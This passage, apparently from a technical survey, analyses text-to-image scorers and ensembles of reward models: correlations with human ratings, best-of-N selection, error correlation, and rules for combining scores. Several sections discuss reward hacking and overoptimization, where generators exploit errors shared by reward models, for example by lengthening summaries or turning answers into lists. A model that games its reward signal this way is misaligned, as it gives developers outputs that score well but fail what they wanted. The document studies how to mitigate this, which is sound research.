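Each coefficient b is the change in the predicted rating when one score s rises by 1 and the other 11 stay the same, so its size depends on the units of the score. On 2D position, HPS and VQAScore have similar effects across their ranges, although the HPS coefficient (1.143) is more than three times the VQAScore coefficient (0.319). Most HPS scores lie between about 0.25 and 0.5, and moving across that range changes the predicted rating by about 0.29. VQAScore can move from 0 to 1, which changes the rating by 0.32. Multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of its score would allow a fair comparison between scorers.

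A coefficient also depends on which other scorers are in the model. On colour, B-VQA has a correlation of 0.610 with human ratings but a coefficient of −0.092. DA Score and TIFA use similar questions, so B-VQA adds little information once the model includes them, and its negative coefficient doesn't mean that people dislike pictures with high B-VQA scores. PickScore's coefficient is 2.467 on colour and −2.801 on 3D position. This difference probably reflects its narrow range and its overlap with other scorers more than a real reversal.

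Many of the coefficients are exactly zero, which ordinary least squares almost never produces, so the fit probably used a penalty or dropped some predictors. On complex prompts, only VQAScore (0.246), ImageReward (0.223) and TIFA (0.214) have nonzero coefficients. ImageReward's nonzero coefficient is some evidence that a preference reward adds information to question-based scorers, since the fit could have dropped it too. The coefficients don't show how much better the combined prediction would be on new images.

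### How similar two scorers can be

The correlations in the table compare scorers with people, not with each other, so they don't show whether two scorers make the same mistakes.

The table does set limits on how similar two scorers can be. Let r₁ and r₂ be their correlations with the human ratings, and r₁₂ their correlation with each other. On any one set of pictures, the three numbers must satisfy

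1 + 2r₁r₂r₁₂ − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² ≥ 0

because the left side is the determinant of their correlation matrix, which can't be negative. Rearranging gives (r₁₂ − r₁r₂)² ≤ (1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²), so r₁₂ must lie in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

This holds for Spearman correlations because they are ordinary correlations between ranks. For ImageReward and HPS on colour (0.580 and 0.219), the formula gives 0.127 ± 0.795, so their correlation with each other could be from about −0.67 to 0.92. For DA Score and TIFA (0.772 and 0.684), the range is 0.06 to 0.99.

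The lower limit is above zero only if r₁² + r₂² exceeds 1. Twelve scorers and eight categories give 528 pairs, and only five meet this condition. Strongly negative correlations are unlikely in practice, because all the prompt-based scorers are given the same prompt and picture. But the table isn't enough to tell whether an ensemble's members are near-copies or complement each other.

### Counting, one prompt at a time

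TIA2, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues, allows a closer look at individual prompts. It has 550 prompts with 50 pictures each from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and three annotators labelled each of the 27,500 pictures as good or bad. The general set has 100 prompts from existing collections, the counting set has 150 for one to six objects of a single kind, and the composition set has 300 for two different objects.

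Kim and colleagues measure each scorer by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. They calculate AUROC within each prompt and then average across prompts, leaving out those whose pictures all have the same label.

| Prompt set | CLIP | BLIP-2 | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
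| General | 0.671 | 0.683 | 0.761 | 0.747 |
| Counting | 0.595 | 0.565 | 0.657 | 0.731 |
| Composition | 0.717 | 0.613 | 0.774 | 0.785 |

ImageReward is slightly better at separating good pictures from bad across the general set, while PickScore is clearly better on counting. PickScore also has higher average precision among the five highest-scored pictures on all three sets, including the general one, where it has 0.779 to ImageReward's 0.755. PickScore is therefore more reliable at the top of the ranking, which matters more for best-of-N.

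PickScore's advantage on counting comes from a narrow range of numbers. Averaging the figures that Kim and colleagues give for individual prompts produces this table:

| Objects requested | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The two scorers are about equally good on prompts with one or two objects, and neither is much better than chance on prompts with five or six. Most of the difference between them comes from prompts with three or four objects.

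These figures also set a minimum for how often the two scorers disagree. For the prompt with four airplanes, ImageReward orders 22% of the good–bad pairs correctly and PickScore 78%, so they must order at least 56% of those pairs in opposite ways. For the prompt with one cat, ImageReward orders 73% correctly and PickScore 18%, so the minimum is 55%. Results for single prompts are noisy when nearly all the pictures have the same label. But the average gap over all 25 prompts for four objects is still 0.21, so the two scorers must disagree on at least 21% of good–bad pairs there, and probably more.

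### Why two benchmarks rank the same scorers differently

On counting, Kim and colleagues find that PickScore has a Spearman correlation of 0.340 with human labels and ImageReward 0.208. Kasaei and colleagues find the reverse order, with 0.337 for PickScore and 0.484 for ImageReward. The two studies use different generators, rating scales and prompts, and Kasaei and colleagues' prompts often ask for several kinds of object at once.

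The two papers probably also calculate the correlation differently. Kim and colleagues correlate scores with labels separately for each prompt, while Kasaei and colleagues appear to pool all the pictures in a category. Preference training lets the overall level of the scores vary from prompt to prompt. These offsets reduce a pooled correlation but not one calculated within each prompt. If PickScore has larger offsets than ImageReward, that would explain much of the reversal, though neither paper tests this.

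Some support comes from GenAI-Bench, a benchmark that Li, Lin and colleagues built from 1,600 prompts by professional designers. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation* reports correlations over all pictures and also tests how well each scorer picks the best picture for one prompt. HPSv2 has a lower pooled Kendall's tau than CLIP (0.10 versus 0.14), but on average it makes better choices among nine pictures for the same prompt. Correlations within each prompt are therefore a better guide for selection than pooled ones.

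### Choosing among nine pictures

For the selection test, Li and colleagues generated nine pictures per prompt with DALL-E 3 and another nine with SDXL, using 800 prompts. Three people rated how well each picture matched its prompt on a scale from 1 to 5. Basic prompts involve objects, attributes and relations. Advanced prompts add counting, comparison or logic such as negation. The table shows how much the average rating improves over a random choice when each scorer picks one picture out of nine.

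| Chosen by | DALL-E 3, basic | DALL-E 3, advanced | SDXL, basic | SDXL, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +0.02 | −0.04 | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| HPSv2 | +0.06 | +0.01 | +0.17 | +0.12 |
| ImageReward | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| PickScore | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.19 | +0.14 |
| VQAScore | +0.09 | +0.30 | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| The human ratings themselves | +0.32 | +0.71 | +0.57 | +0.67 |

On basic prompts with DALL-E 3, PickScore does as well as VQAScore. On advanced prompts, VQAScore achieves about 42% of the largest possible gain and PickScore about 7%. The difference is smaller with SDXL, the weaker generator, where VQAScore achieves 40% and PickScore 21%. A stronger generator makes fewer crude errors, and the preference rewards seem to help little with the subtler ones that remain. The last row somewhat overstates what a perfect scorer could achieve, because the same noisy ratings are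 used to select the images and to evaluate them.

Adding more candidate images improves results with some scorers and worsens them with others. As the number of DALL-E 3 images rose from three to nine, VQAScore's gain on advanced prompts grew from 0.16 to 0.30, while CLIP went from a gain of 0.02 to a loss of 0.04. On basic prompts, ImageReward went from a gain of 0.04 to a loss of 0.02. Both declines are small, but they are in the direction that reward hacking would produce.

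Several of the researchers also developed VQAScore, so an independent replication would be useful. They do report that it miscounts large numbers of objects, overlooks small details, and misreads ambiguous phrases, such as taking "two shoes" to mean two pairs.

### Current generators and scorers

DALL-E 3 and SDXL date from 2023, and the generators in the other two comparisons are older. *Arena-T2I Hard* tests newer ones with 310 prompts that users submitted to a public leaderboard between January and March 2026. The prompts average about 430 words. A language model turns each into about 30 yes-or-no questions, and a vision-language model, Gemini 3 Flash, answers them. Some questions depend on others, so if the picture has no dog, the question of whether the dog is brown automatically counts as failed.

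Eleven proprietary generators scored between 0.52 and 0.86 on these prompts. On the shorter prompts of DPG-Bench and DSG, two older benchmarks, the same judge scored them all between 0.84 and 0.97. Current systems have largely solved the older prompts but still miss at least one in seven requirements on long ones.

*Arena-T2I Hard* also compares faithfulness with the leaderboard's human votes. Across the 11 generators, the Spearman correlation between the two is about 0.65, and two systems account for most of the mismatch. Recraft V4 ranks fourth on faithfulness and tenth on votes, while HunyuanImage 3.0 ranks tenth on faithfulness and fifth on votes. The paper concludes that a high leaderboard rank doesn't predict faithfulness, but these figures support only the weaker claim that it is an imperfect predictor.

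The checklist is fairly stable. When a different language model wrote the questions, scores fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but no generator's rank changed by more than one place, and the two sets of average scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. Both versions used the same judge, so this doesn't rule out errors that the judge makes every time. On a separate set of 1,810 questions, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with a human annotator 93.0% of the time. At that rate, a picture with 30 questions would have about two wrong answers.

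Preference rewards and the checklist still disagree on newer generators. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone raised its HPSv3 score by 33% and lowered its checklist score by about 14%. Training it on the checklist alone raised its checklist score by 8% but didn't improve HPSv3 or PickScore. If these scorers ranked images in nearly the same way, we would expect some of each gain to carry over to the others.

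Khan, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide another comparison with HPSv3 in *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models*. They evaluated five versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval. DeFlowCritic, in the last row, is their own scorer. The fast training method leaves out two steps that help preserve image quality.

| Version of the generator | Compositional accuracy (%) | HPSv3 |
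|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.1 | 6.66 |
| Trained on GenEval's rules | 23.4 | 7.13 |
| Trained on GenEval's rules, fast method | 22.7 | 4.45 |
| Trained on GenEval's rules and an aesthetic score, fast method | 12.5 | 6.89 |
| Trained on DeFlowCritic, fast method | 21.4 | 8.07 |

The two measures agree on the order of five of the ten pairs of versions and disagree on the other five, so Kendall's tau is 0. HPSv3 ranks the version with the aesthetic score above the original, although its compositional accuracy is almost a third lower. On the *T2I-CompBench++* prompts, the measures disagree on three of the ten pairs, so tau is 0.4. Neither figure is precise, because there are only five versions and Khan and colleagues didn't repeat the training runs. But the figures do show that HPSv3 is an unreliable proxy for compositional accuracy, even on recent generators.

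CLIP, by contrast, still helps somewhat. Using it to select the best of eight images from the original generator raised GenEval2 accuracy from 18.1% to 22.0% but slightly lowered the average HPSv3 score, from 6.66 to 6.58. Using DeFlowCritic to select among eight half-finished images raised accuracy to 24.1% and the HPSv3 score to 7.32.

DeFlowCritic was trained without human preferences, on 5,007 pictures that each came with one correct prompt and four to seven wrong ones. Each wrong prompt gets its score from fixed rules. If the picture shows four trains, a prompt for three trains gets 0.75 and a prompt for one train gets 0.25. Huang and colleagues' detector-based rule gives half the credit for the right object and half for the exact number, so it would give 0.5 in both cases. Even two scorers designed only to measure faithfulness can therefore differ on whether one counting error is worse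 than another.

Khan and colleagues also compared generators trained on DeFlowCritic with generators trained on SLRM and DINA-LRM, two similar scorers that learned from human preferences. On users' prompts, the three had nearly the same HPSv3 scores, between 9.62 and 9.89. On GenEval, the generator trained on DeFlowCritic reached 90.7% and the other two 68% to 69%. The comparison favours DeFlowCritic because its generator had trained on GenEval prompts, but it shows that generators with similar HPSv3 scores can differ widely in how well they handle composition.

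DeFlowCritic apparently learned to reward the look of its training pictures as well as their correctness, although its training never labelled one picture as more attractive than another. Khan and colleagues collected pictures from three sources and kept only those that a vision-language model judged fully correct, 200 from each source. Pictures from GPT-Image-1.5, which had produced the training pictures, scored 0.97 on average, while those from the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.82.

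## When averaging reward models helps and when it cannot

Averaging a reward model that judges colours well with one that judges positions well may give more accurate scores than either model alone. The average's accuracy may also fall between theirs, in which case a developer would do better to use the stronger model alone. The outcome depends on how large the models' errors are and how often they make the same ones.

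### The error that averaging leaves in place

Suppose that reward model j gives picture x the score

r_j(x) = q(x) + b_j + e_j(x)

where q(x) is the quality that the score stands for, b_j is a constant for the prompt, and e_j(x) is the model's error on this picture. Subtracting the scores of pictures A and B removes the constant and leaves the true gap, q(A) − q(B), plus an error, e_j(A) − e_j(B). Let this error have an average of zero and a variance of s² for every model, and let c be the correlation between the errors of any two models. If k models are averaged, the variance of the remaining error is

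(1/k²) · [k s² + k(k − 1) c s²] = s² (c + (1 − c)/k)

The bracket adds up k variances, one per model, and k(k − 1) covariances, one per ordered pair of models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) bases its analysis of language-model judges on the same formula. When c is positive, each model's error can be split into a part shared by all the models, with variance cs², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − c)s². Averaging divides the variance of the individual part by k and leaves the shared part unchanged.

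If two pictures have a true gap of 1 and the errors are normally distributed with variance s² = 1, a single model ranks the pair correctly 84% of the time. Averaging four models reduces the variance to 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4 when c = 0.2, but only to 0.7 when c = 0.6.

| Error correlation c | One model | Four models | Limit with ever more models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 94% | 99% |
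| 0.6 | 84% | 88% | 90% |

At c = 0.6, going from one model to four gains about four percentage points, and all further models together gain about two.

Dividing s² by the variance of the averaged error gives the number of independent models that would do equally well, k/(1 + (k − 1)c). Four models with c = 0.6 are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and adding more models cannot raise that number above 1/c, or 1.7. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. The majority answer among 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more with the same correlation could raise that to at most 2.6. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single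 model on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable interpretations. But the panel was also equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on RewardBench, where the task is to choose the better of two answers. These are text tasks, and the correlations between image scorers could be higher or lower.

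Best-of-N sampling counteracts the benefit of averaging. Afrin and Shihab prove that if large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the highest-scoring of N pictures is overrated by at most √(2v ln N) on average, apart from the constant for the prompt. Here v is the variance of the averaged error in one picture's score. Replacing one model with four lowers this limit by 37% if c = 0.2 and by 16% if c = 0.6. Enlarging the pool from 16 pictures to 256 raises it by 41%. Together, the two changes lower the limit by 11% if c = 0.2, so about 70% of the gain from averaging is lost, and raise it by 18% if c = 0.6. A larger pool also contains better pictures, so more overrating doesn't necessarily mean a worse choice.

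### When a weaker member hurts

The formula assumes that all members are equally accurate. If two models have uncorrelated errors with variances v₁ and v₂, and the second model is weaker, their equally weighted average has an error variance of (v₁ + v₂)/4. The average is therefore more accurate than the better model alone only if v₂ is less than 3v₁.

Correlated errors make the condition stricter. The variance of the average is then (v₁ + v₂ + 2c√(v₁v₂))/4. Writing t for √(v₂/v₁), this is below v₁ only if t² + 2ct − 3 < 0, which means

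t < √(c² + 3) − c

The table applies this to the earlier example, where the better model ranks the pair correctly 84% of the time.

| Error correlation c | Highest tolerable v₂/v₁ | Accuracy of the weaker model at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 72% |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 74% |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 77% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 79% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 82% |

A similar calculation works for correlations with human ratings. If two scorers have equal spread, correlate with the ratings at r₁ and r₂, and correlate with each other at r₁₂, their average correlates with the ratings at (r₁ + r₂)/√(2(1 + r₁₂)). Kasaei and colleagues report rank correlations for compositional prompts, so for their figures the formula applies to averaged ranks. On texture, averaging ImageReward (0.734) with DA Score (0.711) beats ImageReward alone unless the two correlate above 0.94. On colour, averaging DA Score (0.772) with HPS (0.219)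 beats DA Score alone only if the two correlate below −0.18. A negative correlation is unlikely for two scorers of the same pictures, so adding HPS with equal weight would almost certainly hurt. On complex prompts, averaging VQAScore (0.638) with ImageReward (0.424) beats VQAScore alone only if the two correlate below 0.39, and the published figures don't show whether they do.

A weaker reward model can still improve an average if it gets less weight. When two models have uncorrelated errors with variances v₁ and v₂, the best weights are proportional to 1/v₁ and 1/v₂. The weighted average then has an error variance of v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂), which is always lower than either model's variance. If v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 4, an equal average has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the first model alone. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reduce the variance to 0.8.

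With correlated errors, the best weight for the weaker model reaches zero when c = √(v₁/v₂), or 0.5 in this example. Above that it becomes negative, because the weaker model's score is then used mainly to estimate the shared error and subtract it. A negative weight is dangerous in training, since the generator would earn reward for pictures that the weaker model scores badly. A developer can rule out negative weights, which in that case leaves the weaker model out.

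Estimating good weights requires labelled data, and the estimates may be too noisy to improve on a plain average. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The plain average chose a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, a version weighted by estimated error covariances for 10.8%, and the judge that had done best on separate data for 7.5%. Neither difference from the plain average was statistically clear. The five judges together beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The model that generated the answers was correct in only about 3% of its attempts, which left few problems that could show a difference between the methods.

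*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a majority vote that did clearly worse than the best single model. Fifteen language models answered multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. Their majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

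### Error and difference of aim

So far q has been a single quality that every member measures with some error. When two members rank a pair of images in opposite orders, one must be wrong if both score faithfulness, but both can be right if one scores beauty and the other scores faithfulness.

Let A be the earlier picture of two dogs and a car in flat light, and B the sunset picture with one dog missing. Suppose two error-free scorers, one for faithfulness and one for beauty, give A 0.9 and 0.4, and B 0.6 and 0.8. An equal average favours B, by 0.70 to 0.65. With weight w on faithfulness and 1 − w on beauty, A wins only if 0.3w > 0.4(1 − w), or w above about 0.57. The scorers are already perfect, so more accuracy wouldn't help to choose w. Someone has to decide how much extra beauty makes up for a missing object. If w is fitted to people's overall choices, the annotators and whoever wrote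 their instructions make that decision.

A weighted sum of reward models has the same form whether its members measure the same thing or different things, but the variance formula can justify the weights only when they measure the same thing. Textbooks do not always make this distinction clear. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces the weighted sum as a form of ensemble learning, and gives as an example one model for factual accuracy and another for completeness. The choice of members also sets weights implicitly. In an equal average of four preference rewards and one question-based scorer, the scorer is the only dedicated measure of faithfulness and has a weight of one fifth.

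Individual preference rewards also contain a trade-off of this kind. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model as a lossy compression of many human criteria into one number, so quite different outputs can get the same score. Two preference rewards that disagree about an image may therefore differ in how they weigh the criteria as well as in their errors.

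Separating the two requires deciding what the reward models should measure. Scoring images higher for vivid colour is an error if the target is faithfulness, but may be correct if the target is overall appeal. When the target is faithfulness, preference rewards that share this tendency have correlated errors. The correlation c therefore depends on the chosen target as well as on the models.

### What disagreement can warn of

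Disagreement is easy to measure because it takes no human labels. Let D be the average squared distance between the members' score gaps for a pair and the mean of those gaps. Under the assumptions of the variance formula, its expected value is

D = s² (1 − c)(k − 1)/k

For four reward models with error variance s² = 1, raising the correlation c between their errors from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers their disagreement D from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises the variance of the averaged error from 0.4 to 0.7. D and the variance of the averaged error always add up to s², so among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one with less disagreement has the less reliable average.

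Two ensembles can have equally reliable averages but different levels of disagreement, so lower disagreement does not necessarily mean a more reliable average. If four members have no shared error and individual errors of variance 2, their averaged error has variance 0.5 and their disagreement, D, is 1.5. If the members have only a shared error, of variance 0.5, the averaged error has the same variance but D is zero. A large spread on a particular picture is still a useful warning that at least one member is far off, provided that all members measure the same quality on the same scale.

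Scorers can all be wrong even when the spread between their scores is small. All four scorers ranked the wrong picture of the book and the teddy bear higher. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on about 99.99% of the items they agreed on.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can separate true quality from an error that all the ensemble's members share. If we add any quantity h(x) to the true quality q(x) of each picture and subtract it from every member's error, the scores and the disagreement between them stay the same, but the shared error changes. For example, if q is faithfulness and h is a liking for vivid colour, we can't tell from the scores whether the members measure faithfulness with a shared bias towards vivid pictures, or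 correctly measure a mixture of faithfulness and vividness.

Detecting shared error therefore requires an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings. But ratings are noisy, and if a developer estimates the ensemble's error by subtracting them from the average score, a rater's mistake looks the same as an error shared by every member. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures with independent errors. The developer estimates the ensemble's error against each measure and takes the covariance of the two estimates, in which the measures' errors cancel on average.

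Independence is hard to achieve if the outside measures are also learned models. Two such models that Afrin and Shihab tried, from different model families, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. An ensemble could look reliable by one measure and unreliable by the other.

### Ensembles of reward models for language

The case for using ensembles against reward hacking comes largely from two 2023 studies of language models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. In some experiments, they first flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five members with the same pretrained network and the same data. The members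 differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final result over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the plain average still led to overoptimization, but the minimum of the scores and an average with a variance penalty did not. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) later derived all three rules from one expression.

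In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original generator. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final quality. Increasing the ensemble from four members to five improved results little. With noisy labels, the variance between members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the generator was trained on their average, but only about 20% when it was trained with the variance penalty. The generator trained on the average had apparently moved towards answers that some members overrated.

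This design favours ensembles in one respect. The large reward model defined quality, so the experiment could reveal the five members' errors in copying it but not any biases they all learned from it. For example, if the large model scored answers higher for being long, an ensemble that did the same would have looked accurate.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and varied the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times per task. At the largest size, the 25 reward models for summarizing online posts had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data (71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8). But when two of them scored the same 64 summaries, they scored the same summary highest 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained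 model and 26% if they didn't.

The table compares ensembles of five reward models, combined by a plain average, on this task. A larger reward model scored the results, and a win means the chosen summary scored higher than one from the original generator. The last three rows give the larger model's average score after reinforcement learning, again with a penalty for moving away from the original generator.

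| Measure | Single model | Same pretraining, different fine-tuning | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 win rate, 3 billion parameters | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Score, 770 million parameters, weak penalty | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| Score, 220 million parameters, weak penalty | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| Score, 220 million parameters, penalty ten times as strong | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |

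More than half of the gain in win rate came from varying the pretraining. The variance formula predicts this if members that share a pretrained model also share more of their errors. But with the smallest reward models, weakening the penalty made the summaries worse even for the most diverse ensemble. The judge had trained on the same data as the members, so it could have shared some of their errors. A separate language model that hadn't seen that data also rated the ensembles above single models, but it found more reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

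Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the generators had learned. In the dialogue task, about half of the answers became lists, compared with only about 8% in the preference data. In the summarization task, summaries doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the source became about twice as long. A generator trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. These changes appeared both with the ensemble and with its members used singly. Reinforcement learning had moved the outputs so far from the training data that all the members extrapolated in the same wrong way. The correlation c therefore depends on which outputs are scored, since members that make largely separate errors on ordinary outputs can make the same error on the outputs that optimization finds.

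Later work has looked for ensembles that need less compute or are more varied. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three scoring layers on one shared network and reports that this countered the decline seen with a single reward model. It measures quality with a larger reward model, as Coste and colleagues did, so the same reservation applies.

Using models from different developers should reduce shared error further, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors correlate more between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. Choosing the most accurate members therefore lowers individual error but may raise the correlation c.

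*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested an ensemble of four language models from different families during training. Each model judged every answer, and the reward was the average log probability they gave to "Yes", a signal close to the one VQAScore uses for pictures. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but training still ended in the same late collapse. This shows that averaging across model families isn't enough to prevent reward hacking, though it doesn't prove that all four evaluators had the same weakness, because one of them was the generator itself.

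## Rules for combining the scores

The variance formula for averages assumes that all members of an ensemble use the same scale, but published reward models use different scales. For the apple and the deer, the picture labeled good has an ImageReward score of 0.800 and a PickScore of 0.227, which average to 0.514. The picture labeled bad has scores of 1.453 and 0.208, which average to 0.831, so the wrong picture gets the higher average. PickScore ranks the pair correctly, but its scores differ by only 0.019, while ImageReward's differ by 0.653, so ImageReward determines the result.

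Dividing each score by its scorer's spread makes the gaps comparable. The spread is the standard deviation of the scorer's scores over many pictures for the same prompt. As a hypothetical example, ImageReward could have a spread of 0.9 and PickScore a spread of 0.01.

| Human label | ImageReward / 0.9 | PickScore / 0.01 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.89 | 22.70 | 11.79 |
| bad | 1.61 | 20.80 | 11.21 |

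The order reverses, so the good picture now ranks higher. This happens whenever ImageReward's spread is more than about 34 times PickScore's (0.653/0.019). Kim and colleagues scored two other pictures against five prompts each, and ImageReward's range was about 60 times PickScore's for one picture and 250 times for the other. Those ranges are across prompts rather than pictures, so they are only a rough guide. Rescaling gives the two scorers equal influence, which helped here because PickScore's ranking was correct.

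Some developers map every score to the range from 0 to 1 instead. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) does this with four rewards for training an image generator (HPSv2, UnifiedReward, a text-recognition program and an object detector) and averages them with equal weights. But scores on the same scale can have very different spreads. If half the pictures pass a pass-or-fail check, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. A preference reward whose scores for one prompt all lie between 0.6 and 0.7 has a standard deviation of at most 0.05, so it has at most a tenth of the check's influence on the average.

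### Five rules and how they fail

Let r_j(x) be member j's score for picture x, k the number of members, and M(x) their mean.

| Rule | Combined score | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | M(x) = (1/k) Σ r_j(x) | members of similar quality with separate errors |
| Weighted mean | Σ w_j r_j(x) | members of unequal quality or importance |
| Average rank | (1/k) Σ rank_j(x), lowest wins | members whose scales are not comparable |
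| Minimum | min_j r_j(x) | guarding against a member that overrates a picture |
| Variance penalty | M(x) − λ · (1/k) Σ (r_j(x) − M(x))² | the same, with adjustable caution |

Averaging the scores fails when one reward model greatly overrates an image. Coste and colleagues point out that a generator can exploit that model even if all the others are accurate, because a large enough error in one score still raises the average.

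A member's influence on a weighted mean is its weight multiplied by its spread. Under the assumed spreads, equal weights on the raw scores give ImageReward 90 times the influence of PickScore. Weights may not carry over from one generator to another. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) combines HPSv2.1 and CLIP in the ratio 1:1 to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, but 0.7:1.4 to train FLUX.1 Dev, which is about 13 times as large.

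Averaging ranks avoids the problem of scale but discards the margins. PickScore's lead of 0.002 for the wrong picture of the book and the teddy bear counts as much as a lead of 0.02 would. With two scorers and two pictures, any disagreement ends in a tie, as it does for the apple and the deer. A third picture can break the tie even though it adds no information about the first two. Suppose one scorer ranks A above B and the other ranks B above A. B wins if the rankings with a third picture C are A, B, C and B, C, A, but A wins if they are A, C, B and B, A, C. Ranks also have no useful gradient, so they can't be used for noise optimization.

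The minimum guards against overrating as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the picture. But it also underrates a good picture whenever any member does, and it is very sensitive to scale. Applied to the raw scores for the apple and the deer, it selects the good picture, 0.227 to 0.208, but ImageReward's scores have no effect on that result because PickScore's are lower for both pictures. When members measure different qualities, such as beauty and faithfulness, the minimum requires a picture to do reasonably well on both, which is a decision about priorities rather than a precaution against error.

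With a variance penalty, raising one member's score for a picture lowers the combined score once that member's score is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. For example, if λ = 1 and two members score one picture 0 and 0 and another 0.1 and 4, both score the second picture higher, but its combined score is 2.05 − 3.80 = −1.75, below the first picture's 0. The size of λ also depends on the units of the scores, because variance is in squared units. Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation instead, which has the same units as the scores.

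### A constant that changes the choice

Preference training determines a reward model's scores for each prompt only up to an added constant. Suppose two ensemble members score pictures A and B for one prompt, and an equivalent version of member 2 adds 1 to both of its scores. The table uses λ = 1.

| | A, original | B, original | A, after adding 1 | B, after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
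| Member 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Mean | **0.70** | 0.65 | **1.20** | 1.15 |
| Minimum | 0.4 | **0.6** | **1.0** | 0.6 |
| Variance penalty | 0.61 | **0.65** | **1.16** | 0.85 |

The mean selects A both times, because the constant adds 0.5 to both averages. The minimum and the variance penalty switch from B to A, although neither member's ranking of the pictures has changed.

With two members, the variance is (r₁ − r₂)²/4, and adding the constant C to member 2's scores changes it to (r₁ − r₂ − C)²/4. Expanding the square shows that the change in the variance penalty adds λC(r₁ − r₂)/2 to the combined score, apart from an amount that is the same for every picture. The effective weights in the linear part become (1 + λC)/2 for member 1 and (1 − λC)/2 for member 2. In the example, λC = 1, so member 2's weight falls to zero, and a larger constant would make it negative.

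Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant during training by adding a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each preference pair, which pulls the pair's average towards zero. A developer who uses already trained image scorers can instead subtract each scorer's mean over the candidate pictures for the prompt, which cancels any constant. Scores from VQAScore and similar scorers have no arbitrary constant because they are probabilities with a fixed meaning, though their scale may still differ from that of the other ensemble members.

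### Does the choice of rule matter?

Eisenstein and colleagues also compared several rules on language tasks, using their ensembles of reward models with different pretraining. The table gives best-of-N win rates, with 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

| Task and size of reward model | Single model | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
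| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 72.1% | **73.1%** | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | **90.0%** | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | **75.2%** | 74.8% | 74.9% | 74.1% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | **81.6%** | 79.7% | 79.8% | 79.2% |

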